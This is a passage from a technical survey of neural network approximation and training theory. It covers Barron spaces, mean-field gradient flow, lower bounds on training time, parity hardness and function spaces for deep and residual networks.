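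Several authors have proved that the training error falls exponentially fast in the lazy training regime. However, Wojtowytsch and E (2020) point out in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* that this happens even when the labels are random. The path norm starts at about √m, so the generalisation bounds are useless for wide networks. Lazy training also cannot explain why networks do better than random features. With the factor 1/m, by contrast, neurons must move a distance of order 1, and the network can adapt its inner weights to the target.

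### A convergence theorem without a rate

Chizat and Bach show that the mean-field flow can only converge to a global minimum, under these conditions:

- The loss is convex and smooth as a function of the network's output.
- Each neuron's output is differentiable in its parameters and homogeneous of degree 2, so doubling all its parameters quadruples the output. (A separate version covers sigmoids.)
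- The initial neurons cover all directions. More precisely, every path from a small sphere around the origin to a large one has to meet the support of the initial distribution, which is impossible with finitely many neurons.
- A technical condition rules out certain pathological shapes of V.
- The distribution π converges in W_2 as training time goes to infinity.

The limit must be a global minimum. V has the form a·g(w, b), and g would otherwise be nonzero somewhere. Suppose its smallest value on the unit sphere is −c, at the point u. A neuron with (w, b) = ρu and a = ρ then satisfies a′ = cρ and ρ′ = ca, so it grows like e^(ct). Since the initial neurons cover all directions and the flow is continuous, some neurons always remain near u. These would grow exponentially, so π couldn't have converged.

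ReLU neurons are homogeneous but not differentiable, so Chizat and Bach reparametrise them. They fix each outer weight at 1 or −1 and write each inner weight as w_j = θ_j|θ_j|, and the bias in the same way. The squares of the new parameters then sum to ‖w‖₁ + |b|, so ordinary weight decay on θ is exactly a path-norm penalty. The theorem also covers training with this penalty, in which case the limit is the minimiser that the generalisation bounds assume.

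The theorem doesn't bound the training time or the number of neurons needed. In one experiment with labels generated by a four-neuron network, training failed with five neurons but succeeded with 10 and 100. On several synthetic problems, slightly more neurons than the minimum were enough, whereas fitting only the outer weights of neurons on a fixed grid takes exponentially many.

*On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) treats ReLU with its usual parameters. Both a² and |w|² + b² change at the rate −2V, so their difference stays constant. If a² ≤ |w|² + b² at the start, the neuron can reach (w, b) = 0, where ReLU causes trouble, only if a is also zero. Wojtowytsch also weakens the convergence assumption. The loss approaches its lowest possible value if and only if V approaches a single limit. This condition makes sense even for targets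 outside the Barron space, for which no optimal π exists. The result still requires a technical condition on V, which holds for two inputs but can fail for eight or more, and data that do not concentrate near hyperplanes.

Petit and colleagues extend the theorem to smooth activations such as GELU, to networks with several outputs and to a single attention layer, and they allow Gaussian initial weights. They still have to assume that the flow converges. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients removes the need for this assumption. Wojtowytsch cites proofs that the distribution then converges close to a minimiser if the noise is small. But training on small random batches produces a different kind of noise, which depends on the weights.

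### How fast the norm can grow

Let N be the average of a² + |w|² + b² over the neurons, with Euclidean lengths. Since |a||(w, b)| is at most half of a² + |w|² + b², and the l1 norm of (w, b) is at most √(d + 1) times its length,

‖f‖_B ≤ ½√(d + 1) N.

To bound N during training, let S be the mean squared speed of the neurons. Gradient flow lowers the loss at exactly the rate S. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, √N grows at most at the rate √S. Up to time t, √N therefore grows by at most

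∫√S dt ≤ √t · (∫S dt)^(1/2) ≤ √(t R(0)),

because the total decrease in the loss cannot exceed its initial value R(0). Squaring gives the form in which Na and Yang (2026), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization*, state the bound:

N(t) ≤ 2[N(0) + R(0)t].

So the Barron norm can grow at most linearly in training time. For 100 inputs and an initial loss of ½, the bound on it rises by about 5 per unit of time. The norm eventually grows more slowly than linearly, because if we start the argument at a late time, only the remaining decrease in the loss counts, and this tends to zero. Wojtowytsch uses the bound on growth in place of the convergence of π. A nonzero limit of V would make N grow exponentially, contradicting the bound.

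### Slow training outside the space

If a target can only be approximated by networks with very large norms, training must take a long time to reach them. Wojtowytsch and E use this to prove a lower bound for Lipschitz targets. The approximation result behind it compares how well averages over n points estimate integrals:

1. For a suitable choice of n points, the average of any function with Barron norm Q differs from its integral by at most about Q/√n.
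2. Some function with slope at most 1 is zero near all n points, but its integral is about n^(-1/d).
3. The distance between the two functions is therefore at least about n^(-1/d) − Q/√n. If we choose n so that the second term is half the first, the distance is of order Q^(-2/(d−2)).

(The proof averages over small balls around the points, because the L2 error doesn't control values at single points. It also combines the functions for different n into a single target.)

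After time t, Q is at most of order t. Therefore, for some target with values and slope bounded by 1, the squared error R(t) over the whole distribution cannot fall faster than about t^(-4/(d−2)), in the sense that t^γR(t) is unbounded for every γ > 4/(d − 2). This still allows the error to be much smaller at some times. The result holds for every width and every number of training points, because neither appears in the bound on the norm.

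Na and Yang ask whether a smoother target helps. For targets with r continuous derivatives, where r < d/2, the integral in step 2 is of order n^(-r/d), and the exponent becomes 4r/(d − 2r). The table shows how much longer training must take, according to these bounds, to make the squared error ten times smaller.

| Inputs d | Exponent, r = 1 | Time factor | Exponent, r = 2 | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
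| 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.33 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 10 million | 0.31 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 3 × 10^24 | 0.083 | 10^12 |

With 100 inputs, ten derivatives bring the factor down to 100. Na and Yang also study activations that grow faster than linearly, such as ReLU^k. For these, the exponent is (2k + 2)r/(d − 2r), but the network must have finite width, and the hard target may depend on the width. They leave open whether momentum methods avoid the slowdown and what an explicit hard target looks like.

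The slowdown doesn't come from non-convexity. Wojtowytsch and E compare the slowdown with minimising x^(-α) over positive x, a convex problem in one variable that has no minimum. Gradient flow lowers the value like t^(-α/(α+2)) over time t. For α = 0.1, reducing the value by another factor of ten means running the flow 10^21 times as long.

Wojtowytsch and E trained networks with 1,500 neurons on 20,000 points from [−1, 1]^d. One target, the difference of the Euclidean distances to two points, is a Barron function. The other, built from maxima of the coordinates, is not. For the Barron target, the error curves in different dimensions were almost indistinguishable, and the error fell at least as fast as about t^(-1.5), where t is training time. For the non-Barron target, training was clearly slower for larger d. With only 4,000 points and d = 250, the training error for the non-Barron target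 fell quickly while the test error rose.

Training on the Barron target had two phases. Until about t = 7, neurons that matched the target grew quickly and the others shrank. After that, the norm stayed almost constant and the neurons mainly changed direction. This result is encouraging for Barron targets, but the example is very symmetric.

### The needle in a haystack

The sum of squares is also a Barron function, and Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment so that a good network was certain to exist. The global network has all possible connections, and setting some of its weights to zero turns it into the local network, which treats each coordinate separately. Both have two hidden layers, which Zhang and colleagues found easier to train, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about shallow networks. The global network has 50 neurons per input in each hidden layer, and d ranges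 from 4 to 60.

With 100,000 examples, 64 per cent of them used for training, the global network's test error grew like d^3.6 without a penalty, and its path norm like d^1.1. With a path-norm penalty, the error grew like d^2.1 and the norm stayed almost constant. Quadrupling the number of inputs, d, thus multiplied the error by about 150 without the penalty and about 18 with it. The exponent 4.5 for the number of examples needed without a penalty is an estimate from two fitted slopes, 3.6 for the error's growth with d and 0.8 for its decline with the number of examples, n (3.6/0.8 = 4.5).

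Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a better starting point would help the global network. With 20 inputs and 1,000 examples, they trained both networks for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), copied the local network's weights into the global one and continued training. This greatly reduced the global network's test error, but the gap between its training and test errors remained larger than the local network's.

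The paper attributes the failure of training from random initial weights to the optimisation. However, the global network had a lower training error than the local one throughout. Gradient descent minimised the loss it was given, but nothing in that loss favours the local network. The better results with a penalty support this reading.

### When gradients reveal almost nothing

Even a Barron target with a moderate norm can be hard to find. A standard example from learning theory is parity. The inputs are random lists of d zeros and ones, and the label is 1 if the coordinates in a secret set S of size k have an even sum and −1 if the sum is odd. The label is a zigzag function of that sum, so we can write it with one neuron per turn, plus a constant and a linear term, with path norm at most 6k². By the a priori estimate, on the order of d⁴ examples, up to logarithms, are therefore enough for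 a fixed accuracy.

But the gradient contains almost no information about S. Each partial derivative of the loss depends on the target only through the average product of the label and ∂f/∂θ. The 2^d possible label functions are orthonormal, so the squares of these averages, summed over all sets S, equal the mean square of ∂f/∂θ. If that mean square is at most 1, the average for a typical S has size at most about 2^(-d/2), or about 10^(-15) for 100 inputs.

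If we know each partial derivative only to within 10^(-6), one derivative can rule out at most 10^12 of the 10^30 possible sets. A network with a million parameters may need about 10^12 steps to rule out most of them.

This argument covers all statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through averages of limited accuracy. It doesn't cover methods that work with individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination, which finds S from slightly more than d examples if the labels are exact. It also doesn't cover the exact flow of an infinitely wide network, because some of the network's neurons already point in the right direction at the start.

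### Other ways to train

Fitting the signed measure μ instead of the weights is a convex problem. The Frank–Wolfe method solves it with a guaranteed convergence rate, and its steps resemble those of Barron's relaxed greedy algorithm for building a network. Each step adds the neuron that would lower the training loss fastest and shrinks the others, keeping the total variation of μ below a fixed limit.

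Finding that neuron is the same NP-hard search as in the greedy algorithms, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it exactly for every data set unless P = NP. This is a worst-case result about one step, and it doesn't show that typical data are hard or that gradient descent must fail. Chizat and Bach note that in practice one searches a grid if there are few inputs, or accepts an approximately best neuron, as boosting does.

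Consensus-based optimisation does not use gradients. De Deyn, Herty and Samaey (2026), in *Mean-Field Model for Two-Layer Neural Networks Trained with Consensus-Based Optimization*, run many complete networks at once. Each step computes an average of their parameters, weighted heavily towards networks with a low loss. All networks then move towards this average, with random noise proportional to their distance from it.

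Consensus-based training with 200 networks of 100 neurons learned a sine curve with a lower training loss than Adam, the usual gradient method. But both methods used a step size of 0.1, and in the next experiment Adam was stable only at 0.001 or below. With a tuned step size in that experiment, on 10,000 MNIST digits, Adam clearly beat consensus-based training with 1,000 networks. A hybrid of the two methods needed the fewest epochs, but it had to compute gradients for all 1,000 networks.

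De Deyn and colleagues also formulate the method for infinitely wide networks. Averaging weights directly makes little sense when two networks list similar neurons in a different order, so they average the parameter distributions in the Wasserstein distance, which matches up the neurons first. They prove that the spread between the networks shrinks by a fixed factor in each step, so the networks converge to one another, though not necessarily to a good network. The proof also leaves out the noise, which lets the method explore.

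### What a theorem for Barron targets would need

Wojtowytsch and E conclude that any convergence proof for the mean-field flow must either assume that a minimiser exists or allow slow rates in high dimension. A minimiser exists for a Barron target, so their lower bound doesn't apply, but nobody has proved a good upper bound for general Barron targets. The first step would be to prove that the flow converges, instead of assuming it, and to find a rate.

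The path norm also has to grow more slowly than linearly, because linear growth is too fast for useful generalisation bounds. If the loss fell like 1/t, as it typically does in convex problems, and did so steadily, then √S would be of order 1/t. By the argument above, √N would then grow at most like log t and the Barron norm at most like (log t)². A path-norm penalty would limit the norm directly, but the proof would then have to cover the penalised flow.

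Finally, a result for infinite width has to carry over to networks of realistic size. The parity example shows that no theorem allowing any data distribution and gradients with errors like those above can guarantee that networks of polynomial size learn every Barron target in time polynomial in d and the norm. Such a guarantee would need further assumptions about the target or the data. Petit and colleagues cite such progress for targets that depend on a single direction, where the finite network provably stays close to the mean-field flow for a polynomial training time.

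## Spaces for deeper networks and what one hidden layer cannot do

Some simple functions, such as the maximum of four numbers, have an infinite Barron norm, so shallow networks of bounded norm can't approximate them arbitrarily well. With a second hidden layer, six neurons represent this maximum exactly.

### The maximum of four numbers

In a network with two hidden layers, the neurons of the second layer take the outputs of the first as their inputs. To find the largest of four numbers, we compare them in pairs and then compare the winners:

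u = max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + σ(x_1 − x_2)

v = max(x_3, x_4) = x_4 + σ(x_3 − x_4)

max(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = v + σ(u − v)

On the unit cube, x_2, x_4 and v are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The first hidden layer then consists of σ(x_2), σ(x_1 − x_2), σ(x_4) and σ(x_3 − x_4), and the second layer consists of σ(v) and σ(u − v). For the input (0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.4), u is 0.7 and v is 0.9, so σ(u − v) is 0 and the output is 0.9.

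To find the path norm of a deeper network, we again multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input or bias to the output, then add up the products. Here u and v have path norm 3 each, so σ(v) adds 3 and σ(u − v) adds 6, for a total of 9. Each further round of comparisons triples the path norm. For 1,024 numbers we need ten hidden layers, so the path norm is 3^10 = 59,049.

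No shallow network of finite norm can represent this function, because the function's kinks cover only parts of hyperplanes, as do those of the maximum of three coordinates. Shallow networks can approximate it, but their path norms grow without limit as the error approaches zero.

### Outside the space, or inside with a huge norm

A depth separation is a result showing that deeper networks represent or approximate some functions much more efficiently than shallower ones. If we measure efficiency by the norm, such a function may lie outside the Barron space, or inside it with a norm that grows exponentially with d. Radial bumps on [−1, 1]^d give examples of both cases.

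Let f(x) = φ(|x|), where φ(r) equals 1 up to r = 1/2, falls in a straight line to 0 at r = 1 and stays there. As a network, φ(r) = 1 − 2σ(r − 1/2) + 2σ(r − 1). We have already written |x| as an infinite shallow network with path norm 2d, using the l1 norm of the weights. Putting φ on top gives a network with two hidden layers and path norm

1 + 2(2d + 1/2) + 2(2d + 1) = 8d + 4,

or 804 for 100 inputs. But f has kinks along two spheres, so for two or more inputs its Barron norm is infinite.

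Rounding the corners of φ makes f infinitely smooth, and therefore a Barron function. Its Barron norm still grows at least like √d (4/3)^(d/2), because f equals 1 on the ball of radius 1/2 and 0 outside the unit ball. With two hidden layers, the path norm still grows only linearly in d. It is at most 16d + 9 if the slope of φ falls once to −4 and rises back to 0.

The direct theorem guarantees the rate m^(-1/2) for the rounded bump, with an exponentially large factor in front, but guarantees nothing for the bump with corners. Neither fact determines how many neurons a shallow network needs, since even a single neuron can have a huge norm, so a depth separation in the number of neurons needs its own proof.

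### Compositions of Barron functions

Both bumps are compositions h(g(x)) of two Barron functions, and such compositions are easy to approximate. Suppose that g takes a single value between 0 and 1 for each x and that ‖g‖_B ≥ 1. Approximate g by a network g_m with m neurons and path norm at most ‖g‖_B. Its L2 error is at most ‖g‖_B/√m, and applying h multiplies this by at most ‖h‖_B, because h is Lipschitz. Then replace h by a network h_m with m neurons, chosen for the distribution of the values g_m(x). These values are at most ‖g‖_B in size, so this adds another ‖h‖_B‖g‖_B/√m. The total error is at most

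2‖h‖_B‖g‖_B/√m,

with 2m neurons in all. Every Barron function is such a composition, up to a shift and a rescaling, with a linear h.

However, these compositions don't form a vector space. The sum of h_1(g_1(x)) and h_2(g_2(x)) depends on two intermediate values, which in general can't be replaced by a single one. *Generalized Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (2026) addresses the same problem in a more abstract setting by fixing the inner function and treating it as a parameter, which gives a family of Banach spaces instead of one space.

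### Neural tree spaces

E and Wojtowytsch (2020), in *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks*, avoid this problem by allowing any number of intermediate functions. They start with the space W_0 of affine functions w·x + b, with norm |w| + |b|. For L = 1, 2, 3, …, the space W_L then contains the functions

f(x) = ∫ σ(g(x)) dμ(g),

where μ is a signed measure on the unit ball of W_(L−1). The norm of f is the smallest total variation of any such μ. W_1 is the Barron space, and in W_2 each neuron applies ReLU to a whole Barron function.

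The unit ball of W_(L−1) is infinite-dimensional if L is at least 2, but it is still compact for uniform convergence. Its functions share the same bounds on their values and slopes, so every sequence of them has a uniformly convergent subsequence. The proofs for the Barron space therefore carry over and show that W_L is a Banach space, that the norm of a finite network is at most its path norm, and that limits of networks with bounded path norm stay in W_L.

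Adding layers never increases the norm. A neuron's output σ(g(x)) is never negative, so applying ReLU again leaves it unchanged. Any measure that represents f in W_L therefore also represents it in W_(L+1). E and Wojtowytsch prove this norm bound with an extra factor of 2. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2026) removes the factor by showing that the unit balls are nested.

E and Wojtowytsch call W_L a neural tree space, because every neuron may have its own copy of the layers below it. In an ordinary network, neurons share those layers. Copying doesn't change which functions are available, but it matters a great deal in their approximation theorem:

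1. Sample m functions g_1, …, g_m from the measure that represents f. This is the usual sampling argument, with an error of order ‖f‖/√m.
2. Each g_i is itself an infinite network with L − 1 hidden layers. Approximate each of them separately in the same way, and continue down to the affine functions.

If the inputs lie in a ball of radius R, the total error is at most L(2 + R)‖f‖/√m. But the widths are m, m², …, m^L from the last hidden layer to the first, so the number of parameters N grows like m^(2L−1). The error is therefore of order N^(-1/(4L−2)). Halving it takes 4 times as many parameters with one hidden layer, 64 times as many with two and 1,024 times as many with three. E and Wojtowytsch describe this as a "curse of depth" and don't know whether a better rate is possible. (Many of these parameters are zero. Stored as a tree, the network has only about (d + L)m^L weights.)

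The size of the space doesn't rule out a better rate. Nakhleh and Nowak show that describing a function in the unit ball of W_L to accuracy ε takes at most on the order of (L + log d)/ε² bits. With q bits, the error is therefore at most of order q^(-1/2) at every depth.

Deeper networks also need little extra data. E and Wojtowytsch bound the Rademacher complexity of the unit ball by 2^L √(2 ln(2d + 2)/n), which grows by a factor of 512 between one hidden layer and ten. But in Nakhleh and Nowak's bound L appears only under the square root, and for 100-dimensional inputs the same increase in depth raises the bound by a factor of about 1.4.

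### What depth adds at a fixed norm

With one input, depth adds almost nothing to the space. Nakhleh and Nowak prove that a single multiple of the Barron ball then contains the unit ball of W_L for every L. A bound on the W_L norm therefore limits the total variation of the function's slope at every depth.

This is consistent with the famous advantage of deep networks, because depth can reduce the number of neurons a function needs while its norm stays large. For example, the tent map 2σ(t) − 4σ(t − 1/2) folds [0, 1] in half, and applying it ten times gives a zigzag with 512 teeth. This takes 20 neurons in ten layers, while a shallow network needs at least 1,023, one for each turn. But the teeth have slopes of 1,024 and −1,024, so the slope has a total variation of about 2.1 million, and the norm in every W_L is at least of that order.

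The result also applies along every straight line in higher dimensions, so no function of moderate norm can oscillate rapidly in any direction. The maximum of four numbers and the radial bumps don't oscillate, but they still need the second layer because their folds are curved or cover only part of a hyperplane.

### The flow-induced space for residual networks

A residual network changes its state z a little in each layer. E and colleagues study the form

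z_(l+1) = z_l + (1/L) U_l σ(W_l z_l),

where z_0 contains the inputs, U_l and W_l are matrices, and the output is α·z_L. The state has D entries and each layer has m neurons. Both numbers stay fixed while the number of layers L goes to infinity. The layers then turn into a flow,

dz/dt = E[U σ(Wz)], for t from 0 to 1,

where the average is over a distribution of matrices that may change with t. For the cost, let N(t) be a vector that starts with all entries 1 and satisfies dN/dt = E[|U||W|] N, with absolute values taken entry by entry. The flow-induced norm of f is the smallest value of |α|·N(1) over all flows that produce f. It is the limit of the path norm.

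A flow can represent a Barron function f if its state holds the inputs, a constant 1 and a running total. Each of the L layers adds aσ(w·x + b)/L to the total, with (a, w, b) drawn from a distribution π that represents f, and the total reaches f(x) at t = 1. The entry of N for the total grows from 1 to 1 plus the path norm of π, so the flow-induced norm is at most ‖f‖_B + 1. E and colleagues state the bound 2‖f‖_B + 1 for a stricter norm, which also limits how quickly the distribution may change with t. A flow can also compute a composition h(g(x)) of Barron functions, and its flow-induced norm is at most (‖h‖_B + 1)(‖g‖_B + 1).

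Their direct theorem uses a root-mean-square version of the stricter cost. For any δ between 0 and 1, some residual network with L layers has a squared error of at most ‖f‖²/L^(1−δ), provided that L is at least a constant times

(m⁴D⁶‖f‖⁵(‖f‖ + D)²)^(3/δ).

For m = 1, D = 103, ‖f‖ = 10 and δ = 1/2, this is about 10^127, so the theorem describes only the limit. Conversely, if residual networks with bounded weights converge to f, then f lies in the flow-induced space.

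E and colleagues also point to functions whose spectral norm grows exponentially with d while their flow-induced norm grows only polynomially. They conclude that residual networks can approximate some functions better than shallow networks can. The growth of the spectral norm doesn't establish this, because the spectral norm is only an upper bound on the Barron norm, and a shallow network may do much better than the bound.

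### A ring that needs a circular fold

The elastic ring that Rezaei and Wojtowytsch studied in July 2026 is a depth separation with a physical meaning. The sheet has height u(x) over a ring with radii 14 and 15, and u is zero on both edges. Its energy has three parts:

- the integral of the squared second derivatives away from the folds, for bending
- 40 times an integral that penalises any slope other than 1 or −1 in the radial direction, for stretching
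- 0.1 times the total length of the folds

The height u(x) = 1/2 − ||x| − 14.5| describes a roof with a circular ridge and has an energy of about 9.5. It is the composition h(g(x)) of two Barron functions, g(x) = |x| − 14.5 and h(s) = 1/2 − |s|.

Every Barron function has an energy at least 2π/49 ≈ 0.13 higher than this roof. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch prove this by cutting the ring along rays from its centre. On each ray, a single fold in the middle third is best. Straight folds can't achieve this in every direction, so at least one seventh of the rays have no fold, several folds or a fold in the wrong place. On those rays the energy is at least 1 above the optimum. On the others, the simplified energy used in the proof is at most 1/7 below the optimum. The average excess is therefore at least 1/7 − (6/7)(1/7) = 1/49, and integrating over all directions multiplies it by 2π.

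The theorem requires suitable material constants and a thin ring whose outer radius is less than about 1.15 times its inner radius. The gap is small, but widening the network cannot close it.

### Rapid oscillation with more layers

If we measure a network's size by its number of neurons and don't restrict the weights, repeated folding helps again. Folding the input into n_1 teeth and then applying a symmetric wave with n_2 periods gives a wave with 2n_1n_2 periods. L layers of m neurons each can therefore produce frequencies of order m^L, while a single layer of m neurons reaches only order m.

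Liao and Ming use this for functions in the spectral Barron space of order s, for small s. With L hidden layers of m neurons each, they prove that the L2 error is of order

m^(-sL), as long as sL ≤ 1/2,

and that this exponent is the best possible. The previous result for deep networks was m^(-sL/2). For s = 0.1, a tenfold smaller error takes 10^10 times as many neurons with one layer but only 100 times as many per layer with five. Fully connected layers have about m² weights between them, however. Per weight, two layers therefore have no better rate than one, and the gain starts with the third.

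*Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space* (January 2026), by Song, Ko and Hong, fixes the width and increases only the depth. Their condition is that

∫ log₂(2 + ‖ω‖_1) |f̂(ω)| dω

is finite. The logarithm fits the construction, since each fold doubles the frequency and a wave of frequency ω takes about log₂‖ω‖_1 folds. A frequency of a million counts 20 times its amplitude here, compared with a million times in Barron's condition. Under this condition, ReLU networks with m layers of width d + 4 reach an L2 error of order m^(-1/2). With an additional factor of 1 + ‖ω‖_1 in the integral, the error in the gradient also falls at this rate. In their experiment with synthetic targets of 11 to 27 inputs, the error of trained networks fell with depth at a similar rate in every dimension.

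| Condition on f | Network | Order of the L2 error |
|---|---|---|
| Barron space | 1 hidden layer of m neurons | m^(-1/2) |
| Tree space W_L | L hidden layers of widths m, m², …, m^L | m^(-1/2) |
| Flow-induced space | L residual layers of fixed width | L^(-(1−δ)/2) |
| Spectral, order s ≤ 1/(2L) | L hidden layers of m neurons | m^(-sL) |
| Log-Barron | m hidden layers of d + 4 neurons | m^(-1/2) |

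The rates are similar, but their variables stand for different quantities, such as the number of neurons in the first row and the number of layers in the last. With 100 inputs, a layer has about 100 times as many parameters as a neuron.

The last two rows also give no control over the weights. For example, the sum of cos(2π·2^i x)/i³ over i = 1, 2, 3, … satisfies the logarithmic condition, because the i-th wave contributes roughly 1/i². But every function in every W_L is Lipschitz, and this sum isn't. The path norms of the deep networks that approximate it must therefore grow without limit, which makes generalisation bounds based on path norms useless.

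### A measure of smoothness for each layer

*Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (Welper, 2026) starts from the sampling argument instead of a norm on the weights. For a shallow network, the expected squared error of m random neurons is exactly their variance divided by m. Welper defines smoothness as the smallest such variance over all exact representations, which turns the direct theorem's upper bound into an equality.

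The same idea extends to L layers. Each layer is an average of m_l random neurons, and in the limit of infinite width the network must have zero loss. The smallest expected loss of a finite network is then the smallest value, over all such limits, of

B_1²/m_1 + B_2²/m_2 + … + B_L²/m_L,

up to an error of order 1/m², where m is the smallest width. B_l² is the variance of the neurons in layer l, weighted by how strongly the loss reacts to errors in that layer. It includes the effect of all the layers above. The setup covers many architectures, including transformers.

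For a fixed limit network and a fixed total number of neurons, the sum is smallest when each layer's width is proportional to its B_l. With B_1 = 3, B_2 = 1 and 400 neurons, widths of 200 and 200 give a loss of 0.05, while widths of 300 and 100 give 0.04. Welper also shows that at a local minimum, almost all neurons within a layer contribute about equally to the error. Adaptive splines have the same property, with their pieces in place of neurons.

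Because the layers share their neurons, the widths don't multiply as they do in the tree construction. But the B_l depend on the particular limit network and loss, and don't form a norm of f. The theorem doesn't characterize the functions with small B_l, and the neglected terms may matter at realistic widths.

### Why no deep space has become standard

Nakhleh and Nowak call the function space theory of deep networks "highly fragmented". For shallow ReLU networks, by contrast, several natural complexity measures lead to the same space. The smallest weight-decay penalty equals a path norm, and the path norm leads to the variation norm.

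A norm must scale in proportion to the function, but the sum of squared weights does so only for networks with one hidden layer. Doubling all the weights of a network without biases multiplies this sum by 4 and the output by 2^(L+1), where L is the number of hidden layers. Both factors are 4 when L = 1, but the output grows eightfold when L = 2. Nakhleh and Nowak cite a 2026 proof by Ongie and Parhi that weight decay in deeper networks leads only to a quasi-norm, which satisfies the triangle inequality up to a constant factor. Other authors add up matrix norms layer by layer, and those sums have the same scaling problem.

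The path norm gives a true norm, but it matches practice less well. Most people train with weight decay, which favours removing whole neurons. The norm of W_L has no such effect, and Nakhleh and Nowak's theorem on fitting n data points allows up to n neurons in the last hidden layer and n² in the one before. For 1,000 points, that is a million neurons in the first of two layers, while a shallow network needs fewer than 1,000. Trees also don't describe training, because gradient descent moves shared neurons together. To study training, E and Wojtowytsch therefore use a smaller class of functions, in which the path norm grows at most polynomially with time.

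The flow-induced space instead describes networks whose depth goes to infinity while their width stays fixed. E and colleagues say that they use the word "norm" loosely and haven't checked whether their quantities are norms. Their Rademacher bound doesn't depend on the number of layers, but it uses another version of these quantities, and they don't know how the space defined by that version relates to the original one.

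Nobody has a test for membership in the deeper spaces comparable to the Radon transform for shallow networks. Nakhleh and Nowak give the pyramid σ(a − |x_1 − c_1| − … − |x_d − c_d|) as an example of a function in W_2 but not in the Barron space. They write that other kinds of examples are unknown, but the maximum of four numbers and the roof over the ring are also examples. The question is open for larger depths, and nobody knows even whether W_3 contains a function that W_2 does not.
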